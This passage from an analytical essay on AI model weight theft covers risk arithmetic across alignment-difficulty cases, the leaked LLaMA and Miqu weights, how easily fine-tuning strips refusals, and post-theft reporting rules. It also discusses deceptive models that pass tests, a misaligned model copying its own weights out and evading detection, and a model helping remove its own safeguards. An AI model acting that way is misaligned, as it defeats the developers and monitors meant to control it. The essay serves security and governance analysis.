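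Independence is a poor assumption because the holder and the thief run the same model. If it has a hidden aim that the holder's tests miss, the thief's copy has the same aim. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the safer of the two fails only when the other would also fail. The risk is then (1 − d)h′ plus d times the larger of h′ and t. If both are equally reckless, the theft adds no risk, because the thief could only cause a disaster that the holder would have caused anyway.

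The truth lies somewhere between the two columns. A thief may retrain the model, connect it to different systems or monitor it less, and so have accidents that the holder would have avoided. But the choice of column hardly matters when the holder is careful. A careful holder keeps its risk low mainly by not running the model until it has evidence that the model is safe, and this doesn't stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

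Estimates of the risk for a careful holder vary widely. Two researchers worked through Karnofsky's thought experiment about a company with a lead of six months to two years. One gave the company a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and the other gave it 56 per cent. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but that figure is for AI in general, not for an accident at one company.

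Theft looks less harmful to people who are more pessimistic about careful holders. If h is 0.75, as the gloomier researcher's figure implies, a thief with a t of 0.95 raises the risk by 12 percentage points, to 87 per cent, even if the holder doesn't hurry at all. If h is 0.44, as on the more hopeful view, the same thief raises the risk by 27 points, to 71 per cent.

### When alignment is very hard

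In the two cases where alignment is very hard, the model is equally dangerous, but a theft adds about 2 percentage points of risk if the holder deploys anyway and 69 if it would have stopped.

Even if alignment is very hard, theft can do harm when a developer has locked its model away, because the theft moves the model from somebody who will not run it to somebody who might. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares broad plans for handling very powerful AI, describes progress in a world of very hard alignment as a "suicide race" in which it doesn't matter who develops the technology. That is right if everyone deploys their models, but not if a developer keeps its model locked away.

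About a third of the increase in the last case depends on how the holder reacts. If the theft did not change the holder's behaviour, so that h′ stayed at 0.05, the risk would be about 50 per cent instead of 74. It would also be 50 per cent if the holder panicked and deployed its model but the thief never did. The holder therefore still has reason for restraint after its model is stolen, at least while there is a fair chance that the thief will not deploy it.

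The holder must also recognise that it should stop. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes how the problems change as alignment gets harder, from models that exploit flaws in the way developers score them to models that deceive their developers or manipulate their own training. Exploited flaws are often easy to see, but a deceptive model looks fine in tests. The holder may therefore have the least reason to think it should stop when stopping matters most. Amodei expects trouble to be most likely when models become more powerful than people, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do. Good results from weaker models would then provide little reassurance.

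Suppose alignment is very hard and the holder has a 20 per cent chance of realising this in time. Without a theft, the risk is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 95 = 77 per cent. A theft raises it by 16 points, to 93 per cent. If the holder were certain to realise in time, a theft would raise the risk by 69 points. Better tests for misalignment therefore make weight security more valuable, because the risk is already high without a theft when the holder misses the problem.

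A company that stops before it trains a dangerous model has no dangerous weights for anyone to steal. The AI 2040 roadmap nevertheless favours stopping later if control is good enough. The company would keep improving its models until they could automate AI research, including safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, with the models' help. It would therefore hold the most valuable weights in the world during the months when it trusted its models least.

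The roadmap changes its advice if security is bad. If American companies coordinate well but can't keep their weights or methods secret, and China advances mostly by copying them, the roadmap considers slowing down early "basically free". As a made-up example, suppose the Americans could build the next model in 10 months, China would need 25 months on its own, and China immediately copies whatever the Americans build. If the Americans took 25 months instead, they would gain 15 months for safety work, and China would not get there before them. The roadmap calls this matching China's pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in a 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow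 with it.

That reasoning depends on the claim about copying, which outsiders can't check. If China would need 12 months on its own rather than 25, only the first two months of delay would have no downside.

Other developers also limit what a stop can achieve. The 5 per cent risk in the last case holds only while nobody else has a comparable model. If a rival would build one within five months and deploy it carelessly, a theft just brings the danger forward, by five months at most. Theft increases the risk by the full amount only if everyone able to build such a model has agreed to stop, or if the holder is years ahead.

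Publicly announcing a shutdown might also attract thieves. A commenter on another plan for a careful developer imagined OpenAI announcing that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, that the company was shutting down and that other companies should stop as well. The commenter expected governments to steal the company's models, methods and internal messages as fast as they could, and saw perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the most important actors would heed the warning. A developer planning such an announcement would be wise to secure or destroy its weights first.

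### When alignment is easy

In the easy case a theft raises the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, but only if the thief's copy is nearly as safe as the holder's. Karnofsky doubts that easy alignment would make everyone safe. Even if a project could make its systems safe with about 10 per cent more effort, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many projects might not bother.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more confident. He thinks developers can succeed if they only need to train away faults that are easy to detect, though they could still fail, which would be particularly embarrassing. One critic replied that they can't unless governments and developers start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. The two disagree more about whether people in a hurry will do simple work than about the technical problem.

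Even if alignment is easy, a thief who skipped that work would be dangerous. If t is 0.6 and the holder's risk stays at 1 per cent, a theft raises the total risk from 1 to 31 per cent. But much alignment work is further training that changes the weights, so a thief who steals the finished model gets that work too, unlike a rival that builds its own model and cuts corners. If alignment is easy, a thief who left the finished model unchanged might be nearly as safe as the holder, but one who stole it before this training, or retrained it to remove its refusals, would not be.

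Theft may also matter less in an easy world because there are many other ways for things to go wrong. If ten projects can build powerful models and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 65 per cent. An eleventh project, made possible by a theft, raises this to 69 per cent. If only one project could build such a model, a thief with the same chance of skipping the work would raise the chance from 10 to 19 per cent.

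Safety methods that are easy to use give a careful developer an alternative to secrecy. In the AI 2040 roadmap, the leading company can share its alignment methods with its competitors, who will adopt them if they are easy to use. If the methods are difficult, competitors who are racing hard will ignore them and will probably end up with AI that nobody controls. A thief would face much the same choice. Publishing easy methods would therefore protect people from careless thieves as well as careless rivals, but publishing difficult ones might do little.

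The holder's own models could also help. One of the strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* relies on trustworthy developers using safe AI to strengthen cyber-defences, counter new weapons and take over economic roles that a misaligned system might otherwise fill. If these defences stopped half of the catastrophes that a thief's deployment would otherwise cause, the risk with a careful holder and a reckless thief would be 32 per cent instead of 44. But this help would probably be missing when it was needed most because, according to the analysis, harder alignment makes reliable defensive systems harder to build and increases the threat from misaligned ones.

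If alignment is easy, most of the remaining danger comes from deliberate misuse. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* notes that the risk of people misusing an aligned model doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easier.

### Strategies for different levels of difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* matches three strategies to how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. The effects of theft in the right-hand column of this table follow from each strategy's goal.

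| Strategy | When the analysis favours it | What a theft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development: several regulated developers build safe AI and use it for defence | Alignment is easy, or there is plenty of time | Shrink the gap between responsible and irresponsible developers, which the strategy tries to make as long as possible |
| Strategic advantage: the United States or a few allies take control of their AI companies and race to a dominant position | Alignment is easy or moderately hard, and time is short | Give a rival the model on which the advantage depends |
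| Global moratorium: governments jointly halt work above a certain capability | Alignment is very hard, unless there is plenty of time | Put a powerful model outside the agreement, perhaps in a secret data centre |

A theft does the least damage to cooperative development, whose supporters expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually and only want defences to be ready first. It undermines the race for strategic advantage most quickly. Supporters of the race accept a greater risk of war and pressure to cut back on safety in order to stay ahead, and a theft would take away their lead while leaving those dangers in place.

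The analysis assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that a reader has no other reason to prefer one of them. It describes the second assumption as unrealistic and ranks a moratorium as the hardest of the three to achieve. It is therefore more useful for showing how a person's preference should shift with the evidence than for choosing a strategy. According to the analysis, a country that starts with cooperation can switch to a moratorium fairly easily, while one that has started an arms race will struggle to stop. Securing weights does not commit anyone to any of the three strategies.

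*We need breadth first AI safety plans* discusses a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and prefer one called "Off Switch and Halt". It argues that this option depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan with one condition isn't necessarily more likely to succeed than a plan with several. Suppose a halt needs one agreement that has a 20 per cent chance, while another plan needs four independent steps that each have an 80 per cent chance. The second plan is more likely to work, with about a 41 per cent chance overall. A lasting halt also requires that nobody outside it already has the weights of a model close to the limit.

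*Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the difficulty of the alignment problem from the competence of the people facing it, which includes their ability to hold back from building more powerful systems. It defines "victory" as avoiding a loss of control while still getting the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" as avoiding a loss of control by giving up those benefits. When alignment is very hard, costly non-failure may be the best result available. Weight theft is a particular threat to it, because a developer's decision to give up the benefits does not bind whoever steals its model.

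Knowing how hard alignment is would change what people do. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most...* argues that if everyone knew the chance of success was above 95 per cent, there would be a strong case for carrying on, given the other dangers humanity faces over the next century. If everyone knew that alignment was decades out of reach, present approaches would be "suicidal" and governments would consider measures they now dismiss.

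Convincing evidence of danger would affect thieves too, since few governments would knowingly run a model likely to kill them. In the case where the holder would have stopped, suppose such evidence cut the thief's chance of deploying from 50 to 10 per cent, and the holder, reassured, kept its own risk at 5 per cent. The risk after a theft would then be 14 per cent instead of 74. Demonstrating the danger to potential thieves could therefore provide much of the benefit of security. The worst combination is a very dangerous model and evidence ambiguous enough for a hopeful thief to ignore.

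### Whether security is worth having at every level

Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* comes close to the view that security is worth having however hard alignment is. He thinks aligning the first systems of roughly human ability could turn out to be trivial or "fiendishly hard", so he looks for measures that help a little if they partly succeed and still help if people neglect everything else. The four he lists are alignment research, standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He thinks a small number of very good security specialists could make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable, even for a state.

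Karnofsky claims less for security than for the other three. He thinks a big enough success in alignment research, for example, might by itself put the world in a very good position, but that security could do this only in a far-fetched case where someone builds an environment secure enough to contain misaligned models. This fits the formula, in which perfect security only brings the risk back down to h. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns shares in it and in OpenAI. Readers may want to keep this in mind when he argues for giving a careful company more time.

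Some people object that security against states is hopeless. Brundage calls them "security doomers" but considers their view reasonable, since an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Karnofsky replies that imperfect measures can still make a theft take months. He thinks a careful company with a lead of several months could use its first human-level systems to do a huge amount of safety research.

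The value of those months depends on how hard alignment is. If making a model safe takes a year, a three-month delay gives the developer time for a quarter of the work. If it takes ten years, the delay allows only a fortieth of the work, and helps mainly by giving governments a little longer to agree on a halt. If it takes a month, the developer may have finished before the theft.

The argument that secure weights encourage racing comes from *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, which claims only that security is "not a totally safe win". Suppose the chance of theft without strong security is 30 per cent. Under the formula, with a careful holder and a reckless thief, security lowers the expected risk by 0.3 × 34, or about 10 percentage points. Extra racing would have to raise the holder's own risk from 10 to about 20 per cent to cancel this. If alignment is very hard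 and the holder would have stopped, security lowers the risk by about 21 points. The reduction is only 0.3 of a point if alignment is easy, and 0.7 if the holder would deploy a hopelessly misaligned model anyway. In those two cases, even a slight increase in racing would add more accident risk than security removes.

A developer has to choose its security before it knows which case it is in. If the three cases (easy alignment, the careful holder and reckless thief, and very hard alignment) seem equally likely, a theft would raise the expected risk from 5 to 40 per cent for a holder that would stop in the very hard case. For a holder that would deploy there, perhaps because its tests had missed the problem, a theft would raise the expected risk from 35 to 48 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of theft, security that prevented it would lower the expected risk by about 10 percentage points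 for the holder that stops and 4 for the one that deploys.

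## Why stolen copies of a misaligned model cannot be recalled

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can limit the harm by switching the model off for every customer and employee on the same day. If someone has stolen the weights, however, the developer can switch off only its own copy.

### What a developer can do about a flaw

In April 2025, OpenAI recalled an update to GPT-4o and restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published, and reports that people download that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could stop offering it but could not make anyone delete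 a copy.

A developer that runs a closed model can repair it for everyone at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer that has published its weights can offer an update but can't guarantee that users will adopt it. To repair a stolen copy, the developer would have to give the thief a new set of weights, which would be a better model than the one it stole.

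Closed models are also easier to monitor. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs Claude on its own system. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer would not get this information about a stolen copy, which runs on someone else's system.

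| What the developer might do | With a model that only it holds | With a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | It can switch the model off for everyone | Only the thief can do this |
| Retrain the model | It can replace the faulty version everywhere | The thief keeps the faulty version |
| Watch what the model does | It can monitor use and investigate | It sees nothing |
| Limit access | It can block users or take away the model's tools | The thief chooses the users and tools |
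| Study the flaw | It can | It still can, using its own copy |

As the last row shows, the developer can keep learning about the flaw, and might use what it learns to warn the thief, which the next section discusses. But the thief can study the model too. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe because their developers monitor them. A thief with the developer's actual model would have an even better tool for planning attacks on the developer's service.

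### When nobody knows about the flaw yet

Suppose a thief copies a model in January. In June the developer's staff discover that the model has been deceiving its testers, and they stop using it. Their decision is cautious, but it has no effect on the copy the thief already has.

The longer a flaw stays hidden, the more likely it is that someone will steal the model before its developers find the flaw. If the chance of a theft is 2 per cent a month (an invented figure), it is about 11 per cent over six months and 38 per cent over two years. Developers would probably take longest to find deceptive misalignment.

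The thief may never discover that the model is misaligned. Outsiders found GPT-4o's fault after its release, when they could use the model. A state that keeps a stolen model secret will have few users and no independent testers. Its own tests may also mislead it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

A thief will probably change the model too, but without fixing its misalignment. The thief can see at once when the model refuses a request, so it has a clear reason to remove the refusals and an easy way to check that it has succeeded. A hidden aim gives no such sign, so it could remain after the thief has removed the safeguards.

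It is uncertain whether a hidden aim would survive this retraining. Casper and colleagues say that developers struggle to remove knowledge from a model once it has learned it, which suggests that other things learned in training may also be hard to remove. But an aim differs from a fact, and retraining could weaken it, leave it unchanged or turn it into something else.

### How easily safeguards come off

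Some safeguards are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. They run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. Even a user who has the programs can trivially disable them, according to Casper and colleagues. If the model is misaligned, losing this monitoring may be the most serious loss, because it could catch bad behaviour whether or not anyone understood the cause. Even a careful thief would have to build a replacement.

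Refusals are part of the weights, so they do come with the file. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after attackers had altered them. It scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful help. In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Five of the 21 were versions of one model with added defences against this kind of tampering.

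All 21 models were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and the result concerns refusals, not hidden aims. But a larger model's size is unlikely to protect it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this more laborious. They also found that researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred. A state able to steal a leading model could easily run even tens of thousands of steps.

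Thieves can also damage safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which retraining on harmless material weakened a model's refusals. A thief that retrained a stolen model only to write better legal documents in the thief's own language might make the model less cautious without noticing.

A model may even help remove its own remaining safeguards. When Mindgard first bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, the model still would not help plan a bombing. It then wrote instructions for an assistant with fewer limits than itself, according to CBS News.

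Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to be the most durable protection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) appeared to resist more hostile retraining than earlier researchers had tried, and Bengio and colleagues say that filtering the data can prevent such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. But Casper and colleagues mention an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss that didn't work, and they find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests.

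Filtering could stop a stolen model from knowing much about viruses, which would limit the damage it could do in that area. It probably wouldn't prevent accidents caused by the model pursuing aims of its own, because a hidden aim is more like a tendency than a field of knowledge. A developer would also be reluctant to filter out the programming and research skills that make the model valuable.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

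In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a network whose users download files from one another, so there was no central host Meta could ask to remove it.

Meta tried to stop the leaked model from spreading where it could. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down a user's copy. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned its users not to upload the weights. In a notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against a project called llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 in total.

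The notice may have removed that project from GitHub, but copies of the model remained elsewhere. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta what it had done to track the spread of LLaMA and prevent harm. They argued that developers can update and control centralised models, but a model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once it is out.

Three years later they still seem to be right. In early 2025, Hugging Face counted 193,615 downloads in one month for *llama-7b*, a copy offered by the user huggyllama. In September 2026, the largest LLaMA model was available as *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF* from PhilLovesCats, who had converted it because the original format no longer worked well with modern software. Nobody can tell from these pages whether the files came from the leak or from a researcher Meta had approved. Identical files carry no record of who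 copied them from whom, which would itself make a recall difficult.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked at the end of January 2024, when someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face and an anonymous user advertised it on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model, and that Mistral had watermarked it. A watermark can help a developer trace where a copy came from, but the developer can't use it to delete the copy.

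Mensch suggested on the page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. In March 2025 they were still on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page, with his edit. In a discussion headed *Ethical issue(s)*, one Hugging Face user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral. In response, others promised to upload it again or share it by BitTorrent. By then another user had produced an uncompressed version.

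People also built new models from the leaked one. In August 2026 Hugging Face still offered *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model that the user wolfram had made by repeating parts of the leaked model. On its page, wolfram acknowledges that it contains leaked weights but claims that nobody owns the copyright in weights, because a machine produced them. That is one user's opinion, but Meta relied on copyright in its notice to GitHub, so a court that agreed with wolfram would take away one of the few means a developer has used to remove copies.

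The closest case to a safety recall involves a model that its developer published. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, so deleting the original did not withdraw the model.

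Some copies disappeared from particular websites, but the models remained available. Still, none of these developers thought its model was very dangerous, and Mistral barely tried to remove its own. A government that considered a model a threat to national survival would do much more, for example by prosecuting people who shared it. The leaks are strong evidence that polite requests and copyright notices fail, but weaker evidence about what a determined state could achieve.

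### One secret copy, several holders, or publication

If a single state secretly holds a stolen model, a recall is at least conceivable, because its government could order officials to delete the model, perhaps in return for something it wanted. But the developer could not check that they had deleted every copy, and a state that had gone to the trouble of stealing the model would be tempted to keep one.

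Recalling a stolen model would require every holder to delete its copy. If each of five holders independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is about 33 per cent. The number of holders can also grow without the first thief's consent. A thief's laboratory may be easier to break into than the developer's, and its own employees may sell the file or take it with them.

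After a model is published, nobody has a list of who holds copies, so nobody knows whom to ask to delete them. Taking the model off the main websites still does some good. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users, though not to motivated ones. In an earlier example, 100 groups ran a published model, each with a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, so the chance of at least one disaster was 63 per cent. If takedowns stopped 90 of those groups, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

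Publication lets many more people look for the flaw than secrecy does. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in July 2026 that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder. Even if someone found the flaw in a stolen model, that would not repair the copies, although it might persuade some of the people who had them to stop using them.

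A thief who has kept stolen weights secret can easily publish them, and publication cannot be undone. A developer that learns of a secret theft therefore still has reason to try to prevent publication, even if it has no hope of getting the weights back.

### Whether an old copy stays dangerous

Copies do go out of date. PhilLovesCats's copy of the largest LLaMA had only 270 downloads in a month in the autumn of 2026, and wolfram's page had 28 in a month that summer. These figures are only a rough sign that interest has faded, since each covers a single page and other pages also offer wolfram's model. As developers use newer models to find and close security holes, an old model will also find fewer to exploit. A stolen model that caused alarm in its first year might matter little by its fifth.

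But this assumes that somebody keeps building better models. If the developer rightly stops because it has found its best model is misaligned, and others stop too, the stolen copy will remain among the most capable in the world.

Another objection, raised by a participant in the forum debate about X and Y, is that a small thief isn't very dangerous because it would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing to do serious harm, and could hardly hide that. The participant admitted to being confused about how much dangerous use would cost. Thieves do face chip shortages, as an earlier section explained, but these are likely to ease while the stolen copy remains.

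Users also find ways to run old models on less hardware. The largest LLaMA takes up 121 gigabytes uncompressed. PhilLovesCats recommends a 36.6-gigabyte compressed version as a good balance between size and quality, and also offers a 13.7-gigabyte version that is noticeably worse. Frontier models are many times larger and would not fit on a laptop even when compressed, but compression would let a thief run more copies on the same chips.

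The same participant also argued that a model able to cause a catastrophe on a thief's few computers should already have caused one in the world's largest data centres, where it runs faster and in far more copies. Anyone who fears the stolen copies therefore has to explain why the ones in the data centres didn't cause a catastrophe first.

A thief running far fewer copies of a misaligned model than its developer could still cause more harm, because the largest data centres may also be the best guarded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer runs 10,000 copies, the thief runs 250, and each copy attempts one dangerous action a month. If the developer's monitoring misses 1 per cent of these attempts and the thief's misses 60 per cent, the developer's copies succeed 100 times and the thief's 150 times. A deceptive model could widen the difference by behaving well wherever it expected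 to be caught.

The developer may also have stopped running the model altogether, leaving the thief's copy with no competitor. The argument about timing holds only if the developer uses its model about as freely as the thief does, in which case theft adds little to the existing danger.

Others in the debate replied that a thief might not need the model for long. Their example was a recipe for a biological weapon, which stays useful after the thief loses access to the model. Accidents, like deliberate misuse, can cause harm after the model is gone. A misaligned model could write faulty software that a government uses for years. If the thief used the model to train a successor, the successor might learn some of its faults and keep them after the stolen weights were deleted.

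Recall is also less useful to the developer when harm is fast and lasting. By the time OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, the attack had ended, so being able to switch them off did not prevent it. OpenAI could still change its controls and pause training before running similar agents again. With a stolen copy, the thief would decide whether to repeat that risk.

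### A model that copies itself

A misaligned model could also copy itself out of the developer's systems without a human thief, as Banerjee suggests. This would be harder than the break-ins AI agents have already carried out, because the model would have to reach its own weights and move a very large file past the developer's defences.

A model stolen by people may or may not be misaligned, since thieves choose models for their abilities. A model that takes its own weights against its developer's wishes has shown that it is not under control, so a developer that noticed the theft would learn of the flaw at the same time. The developer would also have no human thief to warn or bargain with. A state that steals a model usually wants the model to obey it, so it has some interest in hearing about faults, but an escaped model might use a warning to avoid detection.

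In other respects an escaped model could be easier to stop than a state. It would have no army or courts to protect it, and it would depend on hardware that someone else owned. The owner could switch that hardware off, and few governments would object. But people would have to find every copy, and the model might make more while they searched.

One kind of theft can also lead to the other. A state that stole a misaligned model and watched it poorly would give it a better chance to escape than its developer did. If the model escaped, the state might be slow to ask for help, because it would first have to admit stealing it.

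## What developers and governments can do after a theft is discovered

A developer that discovers a theft cannot delete the thief's copy, but it still controls its own models, and its government may be able to influence the thief. The best response depends heavily on who took the model and how much computing power they have, so the first step is to find this out.

### Confirming the theft

Weights can leave a data centre over the network or on a storage device that someone carries out, so investigators have to check both. They should also look for transfers smaller than the original file. A thief who compressed a three-terabyte model as heavily as PhilLovesCats's recommended copy of LLaMA would need to move only about 0.9 terabytes, and could spread that over several weeks.

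The investigators also need to know which version the thief took, because a model copied before its safety training may be much more dangerous than the finished one. A thief who also took source code could build a successor more easily. The intruders may also have altered the developer's own copy of the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists corrupting a model's weights among the ways a state could sabotage a rival. The developer should therefore compare its copy with a trusted backup before using it again.

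If a suspicious model turns up in public, the developer can try to prove that it is a stolen copy. If the thief has published the weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own, since light retraining usually changes them only slightly. If the thief offers only the model's answers, the developer needs a mark that it planted in advance, such as a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee suggests or a forensic watermark, which is a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Researchers who compared several defences against weight theft found the forensic watermark effective and cheap.

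A thief's retraining might erase some marks, so a developer would want several. Suppose it plants ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the marked answer to each. If retraining erased half the marks, the stolen copy would still give five marked answers. An unrelated model would do that by chance about once in 40 million tests, provided the prompts are independent. That is far better evidence than a model's answer when asked who made it, which, as with Moonshot's K3, may only reflect its training data.

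None of these methods works on a copy that a state keeps secret. The developer would have to rely on its own records and on intelligence agencies, and might never be certain.

Acting on a false alarm could be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that wrongly believes a theft has halved its lead cuts its precautions as much as if the theft were real. In the earlier example, that would raise the risk of disaster from 25 to 62.5 per cent. A developer that only suspects a theft should therefore tighten its security at once, which is useful even if the suspicion is wrong, but wait for better evidence before cutting any safety work.

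### Protecting what remains

The thief may try to steal the next model too. In the example of X and Y, a second theft four months after the first would cut X's remaining lead from 32 months to 16. Suppose X could prevent a second theft by stopping work for three months to improve its security. X would lose three months of its lead but avoid the risk of losing 16, so stopping would be worthwhile if the chance of a second theft were above 3/16, or about 19 per cent. The chance could easily be higher, because the thief has succeeded once and may still have a way in.

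Three months is probably too short for a developer to secure its weights against a determined state. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 on RAND's security scale, and estimates that reaching SL5, the highest level, could take five years of research and a huge investment. If that is right, a developer that starts after a theft will not reach SL5 before its lead runs out.

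Within a few days of discovering a theft, a developer can delete spare copies of its newest weights, change every key and password, sharply reduce the number of people with access, and move its best unreleased model to machines with no outside connection. It also has to find out whether the intruders are still in its systems, because an intruder who can use the company's computers could run weapons research on them without a copy of the model.

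The developer's research methods need protection too. The talk *Security* describes them as even harder to protect than weights, because a valuable secret can be just a couple of lines of code. A rival that gets them can speed up its research and plan better-informed sabotage, and they are more useful to a rival that already has the weights. In the example, Y needs 40 months to get from the stolen agent to superintelligence. If X's methods made Y's research one and a half times as fast, Y would need about 27 months, and X's lead would fall from 32 months to about 19.

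### Whom the developer must tell

Three sets of rules are directly relevant, and two of them do not cover most thefts. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

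The current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The European Union's rules are broader. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which covers incidents in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

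| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights counts | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | When an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, accesses the weights or moves them from secure storage |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Five days after the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
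| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Faster deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same as California | Two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

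If a government steals a model and secretly uses it for AI research without hurting anyone, a developer that follows the EU code must report the theft within five days. California and New York don't require the developer to report it as a weight theft. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only after it has injured someone.

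The developer may also never learn about the injury. It can't see what a stolen copy does, so it might not connect an accident in another country with its own model. The duty in both states therefore depends on information that the thief controls.

The New York State Senate's earlier text was broader, counting theft, inadvertent release or escape of the weights as a safety incident if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. National Law Review reports that developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) reports that the narrower replacement became law on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January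 2027.

In both states, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that tricked its monitors and copied itself out would probably qualify, whereas theft of the same file by a foreign intelligence service would not qualify without an injury.

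The EU's five-day reporting deadline seems meant to cover ordinary theft, since the glossary explicitly includes outside thieves, but the wording fits theft poorly. The deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, which better describes an AI agent breaking into a system than a person stealing a file. The duty also applies when the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

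The first report under the code must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer can leave gaps in the report if it notes that the information is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, which include assessing and reducing the remaining risks. A developer could probably meet this standard by securing its other models, even though the thief still had the stolen copy. The Commission issued a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's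 *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

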